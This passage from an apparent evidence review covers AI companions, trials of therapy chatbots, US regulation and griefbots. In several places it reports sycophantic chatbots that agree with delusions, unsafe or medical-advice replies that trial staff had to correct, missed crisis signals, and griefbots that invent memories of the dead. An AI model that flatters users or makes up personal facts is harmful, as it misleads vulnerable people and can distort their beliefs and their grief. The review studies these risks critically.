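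Many users keep the AI partner at least partly secret. Of the regular users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and another 25% said their partner knew only some of it. Secrecy appears less common in the Reddit posts, where 4.1% mentioned a human partner who knew and 0.7% mentioned one who didn't, but people who post about an AI partner are presumably among the least inclined to hide one.

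Willoughby and colleagues also compared the 9% of survey respondents who regularly both chatted and role-played with an AI partner to the rest. The table shows the estimated chance that a person in each group had a high-quality human relationship, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and education.

| Quality of the human relationship | Regular users of an AI partner | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
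| High satisfaction | 57% | 49% |
| High stability | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |

The report says that regular use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%, but this is the drop in the odds, and the probability was a third lower. Regular users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy, and they also reported slightly more sex with their human partners.

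Two institutes that aim to strengthen family life published the report. According to one of its headings, secret soulmates "decrease the stability" of real relationships. The survey can't establish this because people answered it only once. Willoughby told Deseret News (2026) that it wasn't clear whether poor relationships lead people to chatbots or chatbots make relationships worse.

If chatbots do make users' relationships worse, one reason could be that users compare their human partners unfavorably with the AI. The report gives two figures for the share of users who wished their partner behaved more like the AI, 50% and 60%, apparently for different groups. Among frequent users, 62% of men and 40% of women wished their partner *looked* more like it.

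Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest what such wishes involve. A 22-year-old man said that he now wanted a partner to be "a little more obedient", although he knew this was unrealistic. A 23-year-old woman had begun taking her troubles to the AI first and had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. But higher expectations can also be good for users. One woman's former boyfriend had never listened to her, and after using a chatbot that seemed to listen, she decided to look for a man who would. If she had still been with her boyfriend and then left him, a survey like *Secret Soulmates* would have recorded a less stable relationship, though she might well have been better off.

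The wish for an obedient partner also raises the question of how AI girlfriends affect men's attitudes towards women. Users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) feared that the way people treat female chatbots could make it seem normal to treat women as objects. Shevlin called for research on whether social AI contributes to misogyny, but nobody seems to have measured men's attitudes before and after they start using a companion. Surveying men only once wouldn't be enough, because those who already want a submissive partner may be more likely to choose an artificial one.

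Women have AI partners too. In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women with AI boyfriends, interviewees compared their real partners with the AI. Some attributed the popularity of AI boyfriends to women's disadvantages in society and in real relationships.

### Is a one-sided relationship worth having?

Willoughby and colleagues object to calling these interactions relationships. They argue that much of the good of a marriage comes from two people supporting each other and working through their differences. An AI partner has no needs of its own to accommodate, so they call what it offers "counterfeit". In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that the AI companion business exploits loneliness and turns intimacy into a commodity.

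The argument from reciprocity rests on two plausible claims: people benefit from being needed, and having to adapt to someone else makes them more patient and considerate. Li gave the first as one reason the students in the Canadian trial gained more from a stranger than from a chatbot. A user can comfort a chatbot that acts sad, but nobody is better off. Chatbots also can't share experiences with users. The 21-year-old who called her Replika a trial run eventually ended the relationship, partly because it could discuss a film with her but not watch one.

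All this shows that a relationship with an AI lacks important goods, but not that it is worthless. Feeling calmer after talking through a bad day is good for a person even if the listener gets nothing out of it. *Technically Love* found that in about 6% of the Reddit posts it analysed, people described loving, satisfying relationships with AI, and several said the relationship helped them cope with loneliness or past trauma.

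The case for AI companionship is strongest for people who have nobody else. Shevlin says one benefit is that isolated users can find companionship they might not otherwise get. Gill cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. Telling such a child that a friend would be better makes little sense unless someone will help them find one.

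However, this defence only works if users have no alternative, and a companion could help to prolong that situation. Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed drifted away from their chatbots once their exams were over or they were seeing more of their friends. Another interviewee, aged 20, felt that she had already had her ideal relationship with an AI and could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family. But chatbots don't always compete with the people in a user's life. One man's family tells him to use his companion app when he has an autistic meltdown, and after about 20 minutes in his room he rejoins them.

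## Can a chatbot provide therapy?

Chatbots can take people through some of the exercises that therapists use, and in short trials people who used one mostly became a little less depressed than people who got nothing. The evidence on anxiety is weaker. It is also unclear how much a fluent, personal conversation adds. A trial of 540 people tested this, and those who got the same exercises in a plain workbook improved about as much as those who used the chatbot. As of September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental illness, although it had let one company offer AI therapy by telephone to Medicare patients under a clinician's supervision.

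### Scripts, specialised models and assistants

"Therapy chatbot" can refer to very different software. A scripted program such as Woebot picks its replies from a set its makers prepared. Many of these programs teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts and change the habits that keep them low or anxious. A scripted program can't make up its own advice, but it responds poorly when a user describes a situation its makers didn't anticipate.

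A generative model writes each reply from scratch, so it can respond to almost any story a user tells. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial of a generative chatbot called Therabot, described the drawback in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". Reviews sometimes blur the difference between generative and scripted chatbots, so readers can mistake evidence for scripted programs for evidence about models like ChatGPT. *The Digital Mirror*, for example, lists Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, although the original Woebot trial tested a program that retrieved scripted replies.

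Companies that sell generative therapy chatbots call them "purpose-built". *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) sets three minimum conditions for the label. Developers must train the underlying model further on mental health material, add safeguards and tests specific to mental health, and reward the model during training for clinically suitable replies, not just for pleasing users. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the definition fits its product, Ash, which was trained on more than 900,000 hours of transcripts. Other makers rely more on software around the model. Limbic Care, a British app, checks each message for signs of a crisis before passing it to the model, and checks the model's reply before showing it to the user.

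Many people use a general-purpose assistant for mental health support. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite one American survey in which 22% of young adults had asked AI tools for mental health advice, and another in which 17% of college students had used ChatGPT for mental health support. Using a general-purpose assistant this way is probably the most common form of AI therapy, but few trials have tested it.

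### Improvement with nothing to compare it to

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 299 American adults who used Ash and had at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, both large changes by the usual conventions. The improvement was still there after a year.

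The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement Ash caused. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many then recover without treatment. The entry rules strengthen this effect, because people had to score at least 10 on a standard questionnaire for depression or anxiety. Someone whose score drifts between 7 and 13 would qualify only during a bad spell, and their next score would probably be lower whatever they did in between. The study also included only people who filled in at least one later questionnaire, which leaves out anyone who gave up at once.

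Hull and colleagues reply that the improvement was larger than the 16% or so that control groups in psychotherapy trials usually show. That makes natural recovery less likely to explain all of the improvement, but those control groups consisted of different people, recruited in different ways. Between the sixth and twelfth months, only 35% of participants opened Ash at all, yet the average benefit didn't fade. Either the early conversations had a lasting effect or many of these people would have recovered anyway.

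The average also hides large differences between users. Hull and colleagues grouped participants by how their symptoms, social support and daily activity changed together. They classed 57% as "non-responding", while 37% improved and 6% improved rapidly. Because the grouping combines four measures, some "non-responding" participants may still have had some relief from depression, but the split suggests that a minority accounted for much of the average gain.

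Van Swearingen and colleagues found much smaller changes among 1,284 ordinary users of Ash, again with no control group. Over four weeks, ratings of sleep, relationships, life satisfaction and getting out of the house improved by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. Average sleep quality, for example, rose from 4.4 to 5.0 out of 10. They had all kept using the app long enough to answer the second questionnaire, and half had used it for 39 hours or more, so they were not typical of everyone who downloads it.

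### Therabot and the waiting list

The Therabot trial, published in March 2025, had a control group. CTBH, the Dartmouth centre where Heinz and colleagues work, reports that they recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot users got daily prompts to chat for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four. Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

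Dartmouth's announcement leads with the average improvement among Therabot users: 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for worries about weight and body image. These figures compare users' symptoms before and after using Therabot, not with those of the waiting-list group, for which the announcement gives no matching percentages. People on waiting lists usually improve somewhat too, so Therabot probably caused only part of the 51% improvement. The senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compares the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but nobody in the trial received cognitive therapy from a human therapist.

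A waiting list accounts for natural recovery, since people who are waiting also have good and bad weeks, but not for most of the other things that happen when someone starts a treatment. The Therabot users knew they had a new app, daily reminders and a research team looking out for them. The people on the waiting list knew they had been given nothing yet, which may have disappointed them or led them to put off looking for help elsewhere. When both groups describe their own symptoms, the users' hope and the others' disappointment can widen the measured difference between the groups. Hull and colleagues cite an average placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital treatments, which is larger than some effects reported in chatbot trials.

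Drug trials control for expectations by giving the control group a dummy pill. Chatbot trials can't easily do the same, because people can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. According to Law360, the FDA has asked for advice on how to keep participants in chatbot trials from knowing which treatment they are getting. The practical alternative is to give the control group something else that could plausibly work.

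### Against a workbook, ChatGPT and group therapy

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison of this kind. The researchers gave 540 Americans with symptoms of anxiety or depression either the Limbic Care app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises, in the same order. The app delivered them through conversation and also let people chat about their feelings, while the workbook used text, pictures and boxes to fill in.

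People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's. This casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots work better because people keep using them. The finding is more credible because most of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, which would have gained from a better result. The trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show whether the products helped or both groups recovered by themselves. Anxiety fell further among users who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

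Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested whether a therapy product works better than an ordinary assistant. They recruited 185 adults, of whom 147 completed the first assessment. One group had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app that helps people settle on a small step towards solving a problem. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only answered questionnaires. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean a larger fall in symptoms, but for well-being a positive number is better.

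| Outcome | ChatMind v questionnaires only | ChatGPT v questionnaires only | ChatMind v ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms | −0.47 (significant) | −0.44 (significant) | 0.03 |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, the product built for therapy, and more people finished all nine conversations with it (62%, compared with 39% for ChatMind). But the researchers planned for groups only large enough to detect a very large effect, so the trial can't establish that the two are equally good. Only one of the two depression measures showed a significant benefit for either chatbot. ChatMind steers its model through instructions and surrounding software, so it would probably not count as purpose-built under Slingshot's definition.

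The most impressive result comes from Israel, where Anat Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed students to an AI agent called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after 12 weeks, 58% of the Kai users who had started with clinical anxiety no longer had it, compared with 14% of those in group therapy and 10% of those waiting. According to ReachMD, Kai's advantage over the waiting list lasted at least three months after treatment ended.

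On average, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did and by 2.15 points more than waiting did. Group therapy therefore relieved anxiety no better than waiting, which means Kai outperformed a treatment that wasn't working. Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough during a long period of national stress, and doesn't claim that AI is better than therapy. Kai reduced depression more than waiting did, but no more than group therapy. Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

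Two other studies add to this mixed evidence. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, gave each of 45 students either a chatbot for practising mindfulness, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. Students kept up best with the mindfulness chatbot, but the study was too small to show a clinical benefit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, describes research in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year, far longer than most trials last. Access to a chatbot isn't the same as a completed course of treatment, but it is what a health service would provide.

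### What the trials add up to

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of ten trials with 1,301 participants in total. It averages the trials' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. For anxiety, the difference was 0.03, practically nothing, and the margin of error ruled out a difference much above 0.14.

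Eight of the ten trials tested scripted chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about Therabot or ChatGPT. Waiting lists also had a large influence on the result, because the three trials that used them as controls included 814 of the participants. Five of the other trials gave the control group a book or e-book, and two provided usual care.

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a different meta-analysis, which covers 20 trials of generative chatbots. The reviewers found a fall in depression of 0.21 standard deviations, but it was no longer statistically significant under a more cautious method of calculation. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant. They judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias and two at low risk.

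The trials differed in their participants, length and control groups, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.21 doesn't show that scripts work better than generative models. Both analyses found more benefit for depression than for anxiety, the opposite of what Shoshani found. One trial of 995 people, run by someone with a stake in the product, isn't enough to overturn that finding, but it is a good reason to test Kai again independently.

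### The working alliance with software

Therapists have long known that patients do better when they get on with their therapist. Psychologists call this relationship the working alliance. It consists of an emotional bond and agreement on the treatment's goals and the tasks that will achieve them. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, usually the Working Alliance Inventory, and have adapted its statements for chatbots. For instance, Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users of the chatbot Ash how often it was true that "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals".

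Users give chatbots surprisingly high ratings. Therabot averaged 3.59, which CTBH describes as comparable to ratings of outpatient psychotherapy, and Ash averaged 3.96 after six weeks. Shoshani says students rated Kai about as warm and competent as the human group therapists. Jacobson was surprised that people treated Therabot almost like a friend, and noticed that they used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, much as attachment theory would predict.

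A stronger alliance with a chatbot is also associated with getting better. In the Ash pilot, users who reported a stronger alliance in the second week had milder depression and anxiety in the sixth. Alliance accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in each. Shoshani found that users with a stronger alliance used Kai more, and that those who used it more improved more. But feeling better by the second week may lead users to think more highly of the chatbot. To show that alliance helps, researchers would have to strengthen it for randomly chosen users and see whether they recover faster than the others.

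Kirk and colleagues ran a similar test in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots. The warm ones made people feel more connected and understood, but emotional health after a month was the same with both. This suggests that warmth alone isn't a treatment. However, the participants weren't patients and the chatbot wasn't delivering therapy, so a bond may still matter when there is treatment for it to support.

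Chatbots seem to be better at warmth than at technique. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored AI therapy sessions on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but was inconsistent at adapting CBT techniques to the individual. Hull and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of Ash, with empathic validation in 97% of the conversation segments they analysed and work on rethinking negative thoughts in 46%. Ash encouraged people to draw on friends, family or other support in only 8% of segments, although it did so more often with more depressed users.

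A bond with a therapist also normally ends. Therapists hope patients will stop needing them, whereas a subscription app earns more if users stay. The FDA's outside advisers listed unhealthy one-sided relationships with chatbots among the risks, so although a very high alliance score is a selling point, regulators may come to treat it as a warning too.

### Unsafe answers

A chatbot acting as a therapist can do harm by agreeing with a delusion, treating someone with a stigmatised illness as dangerous, or missing hints that a user is suicidal. Therabot's developers planned for such failures. During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Heinz concluded that no generative system was ready to work in mental health without supervision. The trial's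 results therefore describe a chatbot supervised by clinicians, which people who turn to ChatGPT don't have.

Hull and colleagues report more reassuring figures for Ash. Its software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed that it had directed all of those people to suitable help. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions and found no missed crises. But that result is statistically compatible with Ash missing a crisis in up to about one in 400 sessions. Across all the sessions, that would mean as many as 18 or 19 missed crises alongside the 76 that Ash caught. Because crises were rare, this would be about one in five of them. The study also excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, for whom a mistake would matter most.

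Slingshot's team also tested the model with its safety software switched off. The model answered ten clinical test prompts repeatedly, and 88% of its answers were acceptable, which is within the range reported for human therapists. On SIM-VAIL, a test of mental health chatbots in which lower scores are better, Ash scored 1.4, while the median for nine widely used general-purpose models was 4.5. Hull and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which 6% of Ash's responses were harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for leading general-purpose models.

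If those figures hold up, safety is a better argument for specialised chatbots than effectiveness. In the exercise with simulated adolescents that the Virginia commission described, ordinary assistants handled crises far better than companion apps did, but up to one in five of their responses was still inappropriate.

Chatbots raise worries about delusions mainly because they can be sycophantic, and a model that agrees with everything will also agree with false beliefs. Van Swearingen and colleagues looked for an early sign of this by asking users of Ash whether they had special abilities that others lack. On average, their answers didn't change over four weeks. One question can't rule out delusions, and a few people could easily have been getting worse without it showing in the average, but the question is quick to ask and other trials could copy it.

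Safety results also go out of date quickly. The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. The models that replaced it in 2026 may not have the same benefits or make the same mistakes. Someone other than the developer would have to repeat the tests on each new model, using long conversations as well as single prompts.

Nobody knows how often unsafe answers hurt people in ordinary use. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that identified 22 kinds of harm from chatbots but found it unclear how often they occur. Trials can't measure this either, because rare, severe harms, such as the deaths that led to recent lawsuits, would seldom occur among a few hundred screened volunteers.

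### Who may offer AI therapy?

In the United States, how a chatbot is regulated depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a psychiatric one. An app marketed as a treatment for depression therefore needs FDA authorisation, but an app marketed for "well-being", or an assistant that people happen to use as a therapist, may not need it.

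On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas, but were more comfortable with using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. They wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing the chatbot, and independent investigators to run long trials. They also thought waiting lists might not be a suitable comparison. If the FDA follows that advice, a trial designed like Therabot's may not be enough to get a product authorised.

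On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* explains that requirements would depend on how serious a device's medical task is and how independently the device works. Developers might have to put a model through something like a doctor's training, first testing it on benchmarks and then confirming the results in patients. The reason, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for conventional software testing to be practical. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency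 received hundreds of comments.

The FDA has not authorised any generative chatbot for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in late September and found no generative product for this use. The agency has cleared some digital treatments that don't hold conversations, such as one for the apathy and withdrawal that can accompany schizophrenia.

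Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency can agree not to enforce some of its rules so that selected companies can supply unauthorised devices to patients through a new Medicare payment scheme. The devices must accompany treatment that a clinician supervises, and the FDA expects the companies to use the data they collect to apply for authorisation later. Limbic was the first company in the pilot with an AI-led mental health service, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Its voice agent delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. Clinicians review patients' progress, receive safety alerts and can take over. MedTech Dive reports that a second mental health company, SonderMind, will offer an app to use alongside therapy or medication, but not to people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic.

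The pilot should show much about safety and whether older patients will talk to a voice agent. It may show less about whether the therapy works. Unless someone also follows similar patients who don't receive it, the results will have the same weakness as those of the Ash pilot.

States have mostly focused on what chatbots claim to be. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight state laws that deal solely with mental health chatbots and restrict them from posing as professionals or claiming to provide professional care. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. Several of the broader laws on companion chatbots contain similar restrictions. Colorado's also covers claims to be a dietitian or a lawyer. Connecticut's also bars companies, with narrow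 exceptions, from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

Rules about what chatbots can claim to be protect people from a chatbot that falsely says it is licensed. Believing that claim might lead them to trust bad advice or stop looking for a real therapist. The rules do little for someone who knows that ChatGPT is a machine and confides in it anyway. They may even push companies to relabel a therapy product as a wellness app, which would leave users with much the same conversation and less regulation.

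### Is it better than nothing?

The main argument for AI therapy is that most people who need help don't get it. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment. They also cite estimates that waits for care average more than three months. A chatbot costs little and is available at night. It may also suit people who would never see a therapist because they are ashamed or prefer to handle problems themselves.

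For someone who can't get treatment, a waiting list is a fairer comparison than it first seemed. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the therapy itself, but that person doesn't much care whether relief comes from CBT or from having something hopeful to do each day. The trial suggests that using Therabot is better than waiting three months.

But people usually have options besides a chatbot or no help at all. A workbook did as well as Limbic Care, without the risk of agreeing with a patient's delusions. The access argument is also weakest for the people with the greatest need, because trials have mostly excluded those who are suicidal or psychotic, and the FDA's advisers were most worried about serious depression. A chatbot can even make access worse if a health service uses it as a reason not to hire therapists, or if a patient who feels slightly better gives up a place on the waiting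 list.

Heinz, Jacobson and Shoshani all want chatbots to work alongside clinicians, not replace them. Supervision makes chatbots safer, but clinicians have to read the alerts, and chatbots were supposed to relieve a shortage of clinicians. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says AI lets the company's clinicians support far more patients than they otherwise could. He didn't tell Fierce Healthcare how many patients each clinician would be responsible for, and that number will largely determine how much access improves and how closely clinicians can supervise.

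## Does a simulation of a dead person help the bereaved?

Most mourners who have told researchers about talking to a simulated relative or partner found it comforting. Nobody knows whether it helps them through their grief, because the studies are small, rely on volunteers and don't measure grief before and after people use the chatbot. No controlled trial of a griefbot appears to have been published. Some evidence also suggests that long use can change what people remember about the dead.

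### How people make a griefbot

The simplest griefbot takes a few minutes to make. The user describes the dead person's character, habits and favourite phrases to a general-purpose assistant and tells it to answer as that person. With more material, such as years of messages, a developer can have the software look up relevant passages before each reply, or train the model further so that it writes more like the dead person. Other programs can clone a voice from recordings or animate a face from photographs. Whatever the method, the model fills any gaps in the material with something plausible.

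Replika's forerunner was a chatbot that imitated a dead man, Roman Mazurenko. After he died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, a technology entrepreneur, built it from thousands of messages the two had exchanged. Krueger and Osler report in *Communing with the dead online* that the neural network also learned from more than 30 million lines of Russian text, so much of its language came from strangers. One friend recognised Mazurenko's style even in short answers, and his mother said she was getting to know him better, but other friends had serious reservations. Kuyda noticed that people mostly used the bot to tell Mazurenko things they had never had time to say. Replika, which followed, offers a listener who need not resemble anyone.

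Jason Fagone reported in the *San Francisco Chronicle* in 2021 that Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, had used a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death. Barbeau supplied some of her old messages and a short description of her, and a language model generated the replies.

Companies now sell several kinds of simulations of the dead. HereAfter AI lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. Other startups build simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Demand may be limited. In a survey reported in Beauchemin's *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (2026), most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot to ease the pain of losing a partner.

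But many people who do want a simulation of a dead person never go to a griefbot company. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to one for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from ByteDance, and several others had used role-play apps such as Xingye. Counting griefbot companies' customers would therefore miss most people like them.

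### How faithful is the copy?

The best-known test of a simulated person involved the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive and took part. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. For each question, participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

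Each question came with Dennett's own answer and four from the model, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers expected 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer 80% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 51% result does not mean the model passed for Dennett half the time, because the other choices were split among its four answers. Each of those answers drew about 12% of the choices on average, and some were quite unlike him.

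This is weak evidence of how well a model could imitate someone's grandmother. Few people leave 15 books behind, and the questions were about philosophy, on which Dennett had published for decades. A widow may want to know whether her husband forgave her, and his messages may not contain the answer. Today's models are much better mimics than GPT-3, but if nobody recorded the answer, they can only guess at it more convincingly.

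Mourners judge a simulation mostly by how it sounds. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 people chatted for about 20 minutes each with two simulations of someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"), and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher passed messages to and from GPT-4 behind the scenes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one* reports that the facts the simulations sometimes made up hardly affected people's experience, but endearments such as "champ" or "sweetie" put them off. One man stopped believing in his simulated stepfather after one greeting the real man would never have used.

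Users also excuse a simulation's mistakes. One of Li and Lan's interviewees attributed his simulated uncle's forgetfulness to the uncle's advanced age. A mourner's feeling that "this is really him" is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

Many older theories of grief held that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead. Since the 1990s, psychologists who study *continuing bonds* have argued that mourners commonly maintain a changed relationship with the person who died, and that this can be healthy. A mourner may talk to a photograph, for instance, or imagine what their mother would have advised. Some therapists already encourage clients to write letters to the dead or imagine conversations with them.

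Unlike a letter, a griefbot replies. The philosophers Krueger and Osler think this could help some people rebuild what they call habits of intimacy. A woman who used to discuss her day with her husband loses, along with him, a way of making sense of events, calming down and sharing time. A simulation that answers in his style might give her some of that back while she adjusts to his death.

A minority of bereaved people develop *prolonged grief disorder*. They still yearn intensely for the dead person at least six or twelve months after the loss, depending on the definition, and the yearning disrupts their daily lives. They may feel numb or find life meaningless, and some become suicidal. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* puts the rate of the disorder at about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural or traumatic ones, such as accidents,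 suicides and killings. Parents who lose an only child are also at particular risk.

A griefbot could make this condition worse by satisfying the yearning for a few minutes at a time, at any hour, without the user having to accept the death. Lindemann's *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022) calls the result a "pseudo-bond" and illustrates it with an example from Krueger and Osler, in which Stella talks every night to a simulation of her late grandmother, Jean, and finds it comforting. Krueger and Osler see a continuing connection, but Lindemann worries that Stella will come to trust the bot itself, so that her bond with Jean never changes as mourning requires.

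Seeing whether Stella can skip a night without distress after some months, and whether she still turns to living people when she is upset, would help show which of them is right. Watching her for one evening would not be enough.

### What users say

Three interview studies asked people about simulations they had actually talked to:

| Study | People who used a simulation | Length of use | Whom they simulated |
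|---|---|---|---|
| Xygkou and colleagues | 5 (of 10 interviewed) | From a few weeks to years | Father (3), fiancée, half-sister |
| Li and Lan | 26 | 1 to 24 months | Grandparent (13), parent (7), someone else (6) |
| Manning and colleagues | 16 | One session | Grandparent (10), parent or step-parent (3), someone else (3) |

In the earliest study, *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed mourners who used Replika, Project December or, in one case, a chatbot they had made themselves. Several wanted to deal with "unfinished business", such as a goodbye they never got to say. One man had never been close to his father and used the simulation to have a conversation they couldn't have had in life. He found it "strangely therapeutic" although he knew it wasn't real. The simulation offered to pray for him, as his father would have done, and the offer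 brought back memories.

People in the newer studies described similar relief. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the simulation made her feel forgiven. Others valued grieving in private, without friends telling them to move on. One woman in Manning and colleagues' study said the first-person simulation gave her "the closure I needed so bad".

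All three studies probably make griefbots look better than they are. Xygkou and colleagues recruited people who were already using chatbots to cope with grief and acknowledge that this may be why they found nobody who had failed to connect with one. Li and Lan recruited mainly online and required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who tried a griefbot once and hated it. Manning and colleagues recruited only people willing to try one, and a researcher checked every message before it reached them.

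The studies also include few of the losses for which a simulation would be most worrying. Of the 42 people in the two newer studies, 23 simulated a grandparent, one simulated a romantic partner, and none simulated a child or spouse. A simulation might be harmless for someone who misses an elderly grandfather but dangerous for a parent whose only child has died.

None of the studies had a control group, and grief usually eases with time, so any improvement might have happened without the simulation. A useful control group would be similar mourners who write letters to the dead. Trials of therapy chatbots can't show whether simulations of the dead help, because those chatbots did not pretend to be someone the patient had lost.

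Users see a risk of dependence. Several of Manning and colleagues' participants worried about it, though more often for other people than for themselves. One woman feared that her brother, who kept asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, would question a simulation endlessly because "no answer would ever be enough". Many of Li and Lan's interviewees were wary of relying on the bot too much. Its mistakes tended to remind them that they were talking to a bot, so a more convincing griefbot may carry a greater risk of dependence.

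### Memories that nobody can check

One of Li and Lan's interviewees, a 29-year-old woman, showed an old photo to a simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this, and she could no longer ask her grandmother whether it had happened. She wondered whether she had forgotten it, or "did the agent invent it?"

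Li and Lan think such confusion develops gradually. Users first choose what to tell the bot, and it repeatedly brings up those memories, which strengthens them. Users also tend to leave out the dead person's faults. One woman said she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Later, users start to mix real memories with the bot's inventions and with conversations about their present life.

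SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward named this problem "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper. People have always embellished their memories of the dead, but an aunt who tells the story of the scarf may at least have been there. The griefbot has no memory of the day, and it makes up its version in the voice the user is most inclined to trust.

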